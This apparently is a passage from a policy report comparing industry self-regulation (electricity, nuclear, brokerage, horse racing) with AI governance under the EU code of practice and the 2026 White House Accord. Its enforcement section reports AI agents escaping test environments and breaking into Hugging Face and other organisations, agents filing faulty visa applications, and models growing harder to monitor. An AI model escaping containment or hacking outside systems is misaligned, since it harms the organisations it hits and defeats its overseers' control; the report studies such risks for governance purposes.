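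FERC could order NERC to produce a standard, but NERC's voters could reject it, and this led to a confrontation in 2010. According to *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2010), an article in the Energy Law Journal, FERC found that NERC was carrying out its directives too slowly or not at all. That March, FERC told NERC to change its procedures so that a vote could not stop NERC from meeting its legal duty. In its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010), FERC refused requests to reconsider or suspend the March order.

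NERC then adopted a special procedure that lets its board, whose members are independent of the industry, step in when voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered. The board first used it in 2024, for a standard on how solar and wind farms must respond to grid disturbances. Voters passed a revised version that autumn, perhaps because they preferred a text they had helped write to one the board would impose. Such a procedure can be effective even if the board doesn't use it for many years.

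FERC's right to demand a standard therefore matters more than its inability to write one. The article's author, who had represented electric utilities, was more concerned that FERC would prescribe too much detail. That concern has some basis, because a regulator that dictates every detail loses the benefit of the industry's knowledge. But FERC has usually described a problem and suggested a solution, while letting NERC propose an equally effective alternative.

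### Compliance and delay

NERC and its regional partners audit power companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review. FERC can also impose penalties itself. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. In 2019, a company the press identified as Duke Energy accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of security standards. Most cases are much smaller, and companies report most violations themselves.

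Because companies report their own violations, the number of violations is a poor measure of compliance. A rise could mean that companies are breaking more rules or that they are looking harder for mistakes. Outages are a better measure. Trees now rarely grow into major power lines, the problem that set off the 2003 blackout, and the mandatory tree-trimming standard is probably part of the reason. The country has also had no cascading blackout as large as that one since. But only a few happened in the four decades before 2003, so the 23 years without one could be partly luck.

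Blackouts in Texas show how much a missing standard can matter. Freezing weather shut down many of the state's power plants in February 2011. Federal and NERC investigators recommended that owners prepare their plants for the cold, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. After another cold spell in 2018, investigators called for a mandatory standard, but NERC was still working on it when plants froze again in February 2021. Grid operators in Texas cut power to more than four million homes, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the standard in August 2021, and it took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the first freeze.

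NERC can work much faster under pressure. In March 2014, the year after gunmen damaged a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC delivered it in 11 weeks, and FERC approved it that November. The industry's vote is therefore not the main obstacle to speed, at least when the regulator sets a short deadline and the problem is easy to describe. Other standards can take years, such as the revised tree-trimming standard, which engineers began working on in 2007 and FERC approved in 2013.

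In 2025 NERC set up a task force to find a faster way to write standards. AI developers would need a faster process even more, because a developer can release several generations of models in the time NERC took to write its winter rules. A law could let the regulator set a deadline for each standard and apply a temporary rule if the industry missed the deadline.

### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

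The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every nuclear operator in the country, including those that ran their plants well, because the public and the government were unlikely to distinguish carefully between operators after a second accident. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their incentive well.

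No statute requires operators to join, but all have. About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches operators at work, checks maintenance and reads records, then discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The institute has graded plants from 1 (best) to 5.

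The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does not publish the grades it gives nuclear plants, but it has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant had done badly faced peers who ran the same kind of plant and were unlikely to accept the excuse that the inspectors had misunderstood. Those peers also had a reason to press for improvement, since an accident at the worst plant could close theirs.

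The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It has taken the institute's grades into account when setting premiums, so poor grades can also cost a plant money. The insurer requires membership of the institute, and a plant would find it difficult to replace the cover elsewhere, so leaving the institute is not a realistic option.

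Even this pressure was sometimes too weak. During the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the plant operator's leaders that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The operator's president and chief executive left within months, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

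The Peach Bottom case can support either view of self-regulation. The institute had identified the bad management years before the shutdown, and its letter helped to remove the people responsible. But the letter had so much influence because the reactors were already idle and costing the company a lot of money. Rees thought the institute depended on the commission, and it's hard to see how the institute could have forced out a chief executive whose plant was still running profitably.

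American nuclear plants improved after 1979. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 90 percent in 2002. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one by 1990. Output is an indirect measure of safety, because a plant with fewer breakdowns generally has fewer chances for an accident.

It is uncertain how much of this the institute caused, because every operator joined and there are no American plants outside it for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the commission also put permanent inspectors at the plants and demanded better training and equipment. Emergency shutdowns fell fastest in the 1980s, when the institute and the commission were both pushing for the same improvements.

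The largest increase in output came later and probably had other causes as well. In the late 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, and many reactors passed to companies that specialised in running them. Because only some reactors changed owners, researchers could compare them with the rest. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that the change raised output by about 10 percent, and Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not decline and improved on most measures.

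In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both inspected the plant in the preceding years without finding the hole. Having a second inspector adds less protection than it seems to if both inspectors rely on what the same managers tell them.

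Secrecy is probably part of why operators have been frank with the institute. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a grade was deserved, and must trust that the commission would act on a poor one.

A serious accident at one frontier AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as with nuclear operators. But most nuclear operators in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching a distant company how to run its plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. An inspector borrowed from a rival would see valuable secrets, so an AI standards body would probably need its own permanent inspectors. A chief executive may also be less ashamed of a bad safety grade if the model that received it is taking customers from rivals.

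### Brokers who must be members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a model for some AI proposals, has more power over its members than NERC or the nuclear institute. It is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for about 3,200 brokerage firms. Congress authorized such bodies in the Maloney Act of 1938, and FINRA took its current form in 2007, when two of them merged.

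FINRA is a self-regulatory organization: the industry funds and partly runs it, and a public agency supervises it. Firms pay it fees based on their income, staff and trading. Its board includes industry governors, some elected by member firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them. FINRA can investigate a firm that breaks the rules, hold a hearing before one of its panels, and then fine, suspend or expel the firm.

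Virtually every firm that trades securities must belong to FINRA, so expulsion from it amounts to expulsion from the industry, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Membership is therefore effectively a licence, and FINRA's fees and rules have force because federal law bars firms from trading without it. An AI body with the same procedures would lack this power if developers could leave it and still sell their models.

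The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA closely. FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to, change or delete them. The SEC can also investigate brokers and enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's board members for cause, and withdraw FINRA's recognition, according to Duncan (2026) in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, an appeals court opinion on horse racing.

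FINRA's supervision and compulsory membership have not kept all brokers honest or removed everyone who cheated a customer. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied FINRA's public records and found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Without FINRA, the figure could have been higher, and some customers might not have been able to look up an adviser's record.

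### What a private body may do

A private organisation in the United States can help govern an industry only if a public agency remains in charge. The Supreme Court developed this rule, called the private nondelegation doctrine, in two cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let large producers and a majority of miners set working hours for everyone else. Four years later it upheld a law under which private boards proposed minimum prices to a federal commission. The law review article *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2025) explains that the boards were acceptable because they "functioned subordinately" to the commission.

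The horse-racing litigation concerns how much control the agency needs. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national racing rules. The authority wrote rules on doping and track safety and sent them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could check only whether they were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the authority's judgment.

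The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. *Off to the Races* (2026), a review by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it. The FTC does not have to write the rules first, as long as it can change them.

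The courts disagree about the authority's enforcement powers, which let it investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. In one case that Duncan describes, private investigators searched a woman's barn and her mother's car. She received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban, and later settled. A vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban for leaving two buckets of a newly prohibited substance in his trailer.

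The FTC can review a penalty, but the penalty normally takes effect before the review is finished. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that this review comes too late. Duncan compares the arrangement to letting private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines only after the enthusiasts have enforced the law. The FTC has no role when the authority goes to court for an injunction.

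The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement too, for example by forbidding excessive searches or requiring the authority to ask permission before suing. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had assigned enforcement to the authority, and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute. That objection has some merit, but it led the court to strike down the arrangement before the FTC had tried to limit it.

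Both courts were reconsidering earlier rulings in light of the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned a private company that helps the telecommunications regulator run a fund for phone and internet services. The company projects how much the fund will need, and the regulator can revise the figures before using them to set phone companies' payments. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the company's role was advisory and the regulator made the decision. It did not have to decide how closely an agency must supervise a private investigator.

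By July 2026 the states that had lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the racing authority planned to appeal its own defeat. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again. FBT Gibbons reports that the Fifth Circuit had put its decision on hold, so the authority could continue its work in most of that court's territory.

### Alpine Securities

FINRA has faced the same objection. It used a fast procedure to try to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for allegedly violating an earlier order. Alpine argued that a private body could not put it out of business before any public official had considered the case.

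In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review has passed, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. A firm can recover a fine if it wins on appeal, but an expelled brokerage has to close, and the court thought later review could not undo that harm, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's other penalties.

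Judge Justin Walker wanted to go further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument about horse racing, but it expressly gave no opinion on FINRA and stressed that the SEC has much more control than the FTC.

The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held that FINRA is private and "subordinate to the SEC". Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) adds that a claim about jury trials would have to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine's lawyer told Financial Planning that the firm would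 appeal. A month before Howell's ruling, another federal court dismissed a challenge to FINRA for lack of jurisdiction in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026).

Making a body private can exempt its leaders from the Constitution's appointment rules, but the government must then supervise the body closely. The fishery councils lost their vetoes because their members held public office without the right appointments. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the racing authority's directors do not need such appointments because the authority is private, but also that the authority was too independent for a private body. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the directors should count as federal officers because they make binding rules. If the Supreme Court accepts that view, a private AI body that makes binding rules would need properly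 appointed leaders as well as close supervision.

Under current law, developers could probably draft safety tests through a private body and help inspect each other's compliance, as long as a federal agency could change the tests and decide on penalties before either took effect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) already has much of this control over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's standards become binding only when FERC approves them, and its penalties can take effect no sooner than 31 days after it sends FERC the case.

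The agency would also need staff who understand AI. FERC could push NERC to improve its standards because it had engineers who could tell when a standard was weak. The FTC has the legal power to rewrite the rules on horseshoes, but it is mainly a consumer protection and competition agency, and that power does not give it expertise in shoeing horses. An AI agency without its own technical staff could satisfy the courts and still approve whatever developers submitted.

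## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is already required to get AI developers and others to work out safety practices together. Since August 2026 it has also been able to investigate and fine developers, so it is not a body with limited powers. But it had outside experts with no authority over any company write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is probably the closest thing yet to convening frontier developers by law.

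### The duty to convene and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under *Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The Office therefore had to organise a code, but no developer had to help write it or sign it.

The code was due by 2 May 2025. Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August. Developers who disliked the drafts had to consider that officials might produce something worse. This threat was less certain than the automatic funding cutoff in the American air-quality rule, because the Commission could choose not to act.

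Developers' main legal duties come from the AI Act itself and do not depend on the code. Uuk (2026) sets them out in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their developers must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, these extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

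A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it meets these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* adds that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the code. A developer that does not sign must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means", a duty that The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* traces to Article 53.

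*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the regulator assumes a signatory complies until it finds otherwise. This may overstate the benefit, because the Act uses the phrase for formal European standards, which may eventually replace the code. Until then, the Act only lets developers "rely on" a code. Either way, a developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the law, so refusing is much less attractive than it would be under a purely voluntary agreement.

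### How the text changed

The code had 13 independent authors. More than 1,000 developers, academics, rights holders, campaigners and others gave them input, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Work began in October 2024, and the authors published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025.

Participants commented on the drafts but did not vote on them, so developers could not block a measure the way American power companies can vote down an electricity standard. But they had better access to the drafters than most participants, because the AI Office held separate workshops for developers.

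The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that developers could now ignore dangers that the law was supposed to cover. The final version is a compromise in which the fixed list of four risks does not include discrimination, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

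The security requirements also became looser. The third draft set a minimum level of protection against model theft, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The final text lets each developer define which attackers it is guarding against, as long as they include its own staff and outsiders who do not work for a state.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that developers had used their access to weaken the drafts. Meta and Google had publicly criticised the text that February, and the US government's mission to the EU objected to it in the spring. The changes to the risk list and the security level fit this account but do not prove it. The drafters also had reasons unrelated to lobbying to prefer flexible wording, because a fixed security level can become outdated and it is harder to test a model for its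 effect on discrimination across a society than for its knowledge of pathogens.

The return of fundamental rights is easier to connect to the parliamentarians' protest, since it reversed part of a change they had specifically attacked, though campaigners and some of the code's drafters may have wanted it too. Developers did not get everything they asked for. Google had complained about having to let outsiders test its models, and the final code generally requires this.

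Negotiations ran two months past the May deadline. The text appeared three weeks before the legal duties began, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national governments then confirmed that the code was adequate, so the Commission never had to decide whether to write its own rules.

### What the safety chapter requires

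The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it works roughly as follows when one of them prepares a release:

1. The developer looks for systemic risks. It must always consider whether the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escape human control, help with cyberattacks, or manipulate people harmfully.
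2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Independent evaluators must normally test it too, unless the model is similar to one that the developer has already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.
3. It compares the results with limits in its own safety framework, a document that it must give to the AI Office.
4. If the risk is above those limits, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
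5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.
6. It monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15.

The third step gives developers the most freedom, because each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a limit that seems too high, but the code contains no number to compare it with.

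Much of the detail on safeguards is also optional. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the code's examples, which include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training a model to refuse some requests, and giving vetted users access first. A signatory must implement suitable safeguards, but it can choose ones other than these examples.

Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks it. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets this commitment and offers a checklist. The Commission published this legal analysis more than a year after the code appeared, which suggests that the code's wording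 was not as precise as compliance staff needed.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that accepted all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company loses the benefits of signing for any chapter it leaves out, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

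According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication, that it would not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules. Google shared some of these worries, particularly about copyright and trade secrets, but signed the code.

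The number of signatories has fluctuated. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 on the first day, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, counted 29 in February 2026. The later list of 22, with xAI, still includes the large companies among the first signatories. The most important developers missing are Meta and the leading Chinese companies, although the Act applies to any of them that offers a model in the EU.

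The Commission said that companies outside the code would face stricter checks. If it had treated them the same as signatories, a developer could have avoided the code's specific commitments with almost no consequences. The Commission has not published a list of the companies it has questioned, so it is hard to tell how much extra scrutiny Meta has received.

### The taskforce

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce, which it chairs, to help signatories apply the code consistently. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

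The fourth meeting took place on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office explained how developers could use data about customers' behaviour to spot risks they had missed in testing. The members also discussed what developers must tell rights holders about the programs that collect web pages for training. These discussions only interpret existing rules, but they give companies an early idea of what the regulator will expect.

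The most important item was the "marginal-risk" clause, as the Office calls it. Under such a clause, a developer could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had begun to do so (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a version of this clause. The company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and finds that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

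These clauses could undo much of what the code achieves. If four developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases one, a single careless release would free the other three. Each could plausibly argue that its own model added little to an existing danger, even if all four releases together made the danger much worse.

The AI Office told the taskforce that developers could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. This is a sensible use of convening power, because every member heard the same interpretation and knows the others did too. But the rival whose release triggers a clause may well be outside the taskforce, as Meta and the Chinese developers are. The Office also did not forbid the clauses, and it is still unclear what evidence it would accept.

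### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce developers' duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. His firm represents AI developers in Europe, so he saw this directly, but he also has a reason to reassure his clients.

The Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to test them, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have an extra year, until August 2027.

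The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

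It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and notes that misleading answers can lead to fines. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it must not give a false answer.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Office sent its questions after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. An expert panel that advises the Office had recommended the requests, according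 to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel cannot question companies itself, so its advice took effect through the Office's power to do so.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties generally apply to models on the market, and these models were being tested. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under this reading, a developer becomes subject to the Act because its containment failed, which is probably when a regulator most needs to step in. But a court may find that the Act's text does not support this reading.

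Signatories to the code promise to assess risks throughout a model's development, including before release. But the Commission can punish a broken promise only through the AI Act, so the promise is legally enforceable only where the Act applies.

The Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said formal proceedings may follow by January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it had asked questions and was assessing the replies.

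### Did signatories change what they do?

The clearest change concerns a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would put a hidden statistical watermark in their text to comply with the AI Act. Other developers that signed the labelling code also plan to use watermarks. The drafters discussed with the major developers how long a text must be before watermarking stops harming its quality, and settled on about 150 words. A legislature would have had trouble finding that number on its own. But the Act already requires companies to mark AI-generated content, so the code mostly determined how they would do it.

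The evidence on the safety chapter is weaker. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit the code in July 2026. The account appeared just before enforcement began, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement focused the company's attention. But a company's description of its own compliance does not establish that it had to change anything.

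Many developers were already taking many of the measures in the code. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant statements from at least five companies. The code may still have helped by turning statements that a company could withdraw into commitments that a regulator can check. It may also have led some companies with weaker practices to catch up with the others.

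Independent reviewers have rated the frameworks poorly. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies had written most of these frameworks before the code could have had much effect, so the grades are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the code's effect. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised the frameworks of three full signatories, xAI and Meta for weak enforcement. Meta had not signed the code, so its framework would probably have stood out more if signing made a large difference.

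That comparison is rough, because Meta also has to obey Article 55, and California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. These laws could have improved practice at both Meta and the signatories without creating a gap between them.

The summer's hacks also suggest that signing the code and having a framework were not enough to make testing safe, since both companies had signed all of it. The hacks happened before the AI Office could fine anyone, so they are weak evidence of how developers will behave now.

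### Would a rule have been better?

Critics think the Commission gave industry too much influence over a text that should have been law. UGGC Avocats, a French law firm, calls the code's voluntary status regrettable "in a way". The looser security requirement gives the critics' view some support, as does each developer's freedom to set its own risk limits, which a regulator writing binding rules might not have allowed.

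Uuk defends the arrangement. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Detailed safety tests written into the Act might have been out of date before they applied. Legislators instead wrote broad duties and had the AI Office convene people to work out the details, which the Office can revise without a new law.

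Drafting the code took only about nine months, while American electricity companies waited 12 years for a mandatory winter standard. Technical experts could also discuss each draft with the people who train and test the models. But the drafting was fast partly because the Act had already settled the main duties and set a deadline, and because developers had already written safety frameworks that the drafters could work from.

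If the talks had failed, the Commission might have written stricter rules, but they would have needed approval from national governments, some of which worried about burdening European AI companies. The rules would also have faced pressure from Washington and from companies that might threaten to withhold products from Europe. The code's flexibility was probably a reasonable concession for a detailed text that most large developers accepted, mainly because Article 55 applied to the ones that didn't.

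Verification is the weaker part of the arrangement. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removing models from the market.

The AI Office has some means to do this. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and has appointed a scientific adviser for model testing. But before its enforcement powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. These 40 have to read reports from companies that employ thousands of engineers and release new models every few months. Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, provided they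 are competent and do not depend on the developers for their income. The Office has held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' competence and independence, which produced the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

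## The White House Accord and proposals for a US standards body

Unlike the European Union, the US government has convened AI developers without first binding them by law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he described as "self-policing".

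### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
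- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes any problems

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer could therefore pass with lax controls that work as designed. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show it to the government or the public. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and in December they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

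On 3 December they also agreed on dates with the administration. Reuters reported that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against. If they helped write the standards, they would then be judging their own work.

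Nine weeks after the signing, the companies had publicly agreed to little more than this timetable. No deadline had passed by early December, so it was too early to say whether any company had broken its commitments. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams, so part of the accord describes existing practice.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company would take a legal risk by falsely claiming to have an auditor, but probably not by openly admitting that it had not hired one. State law covers this gap better, since Illinois now requires safety audits.

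The administration can also hurt a developer through actions outside the accord. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's actions excessive. These episodes give the signatories a reason to keep officials happy. But nobody has said that a missed deadline would lead to anything similar, so the threat is much vaguer than the funding cutoff that stopped Atlanta's new roads.

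### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due around 1 February, the day after the accord's second deadline.

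The Force can call meetings and make recommendations, but no statute created it, and the president can change its task or close it at any time. Clayton has already used the position to press a developer. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. The administration would probably need a new law to require them, or an existing statute that it could stretch to cover AI.

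### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization. Nguyen and Duffy work at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and Tabassi is at the Brookings Institution.

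Developers would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would write its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

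In the voluntary stage, this body could only review and comment, because a developer could ignore the results or decline to take part. In the compulsory stage, it would control access to the American market, which amounts to licensing. Making the tests compulsory would almost certainly take an act of Congress, like the one that requires brokers to join FINRA. If Congress waited until the tests had been shown to work, supporters would have to win that vote against companies that had learned what burden the tests put on them. Congress could avoid this by setting the date or the trigger for the compulsory stage in the law that created the body.

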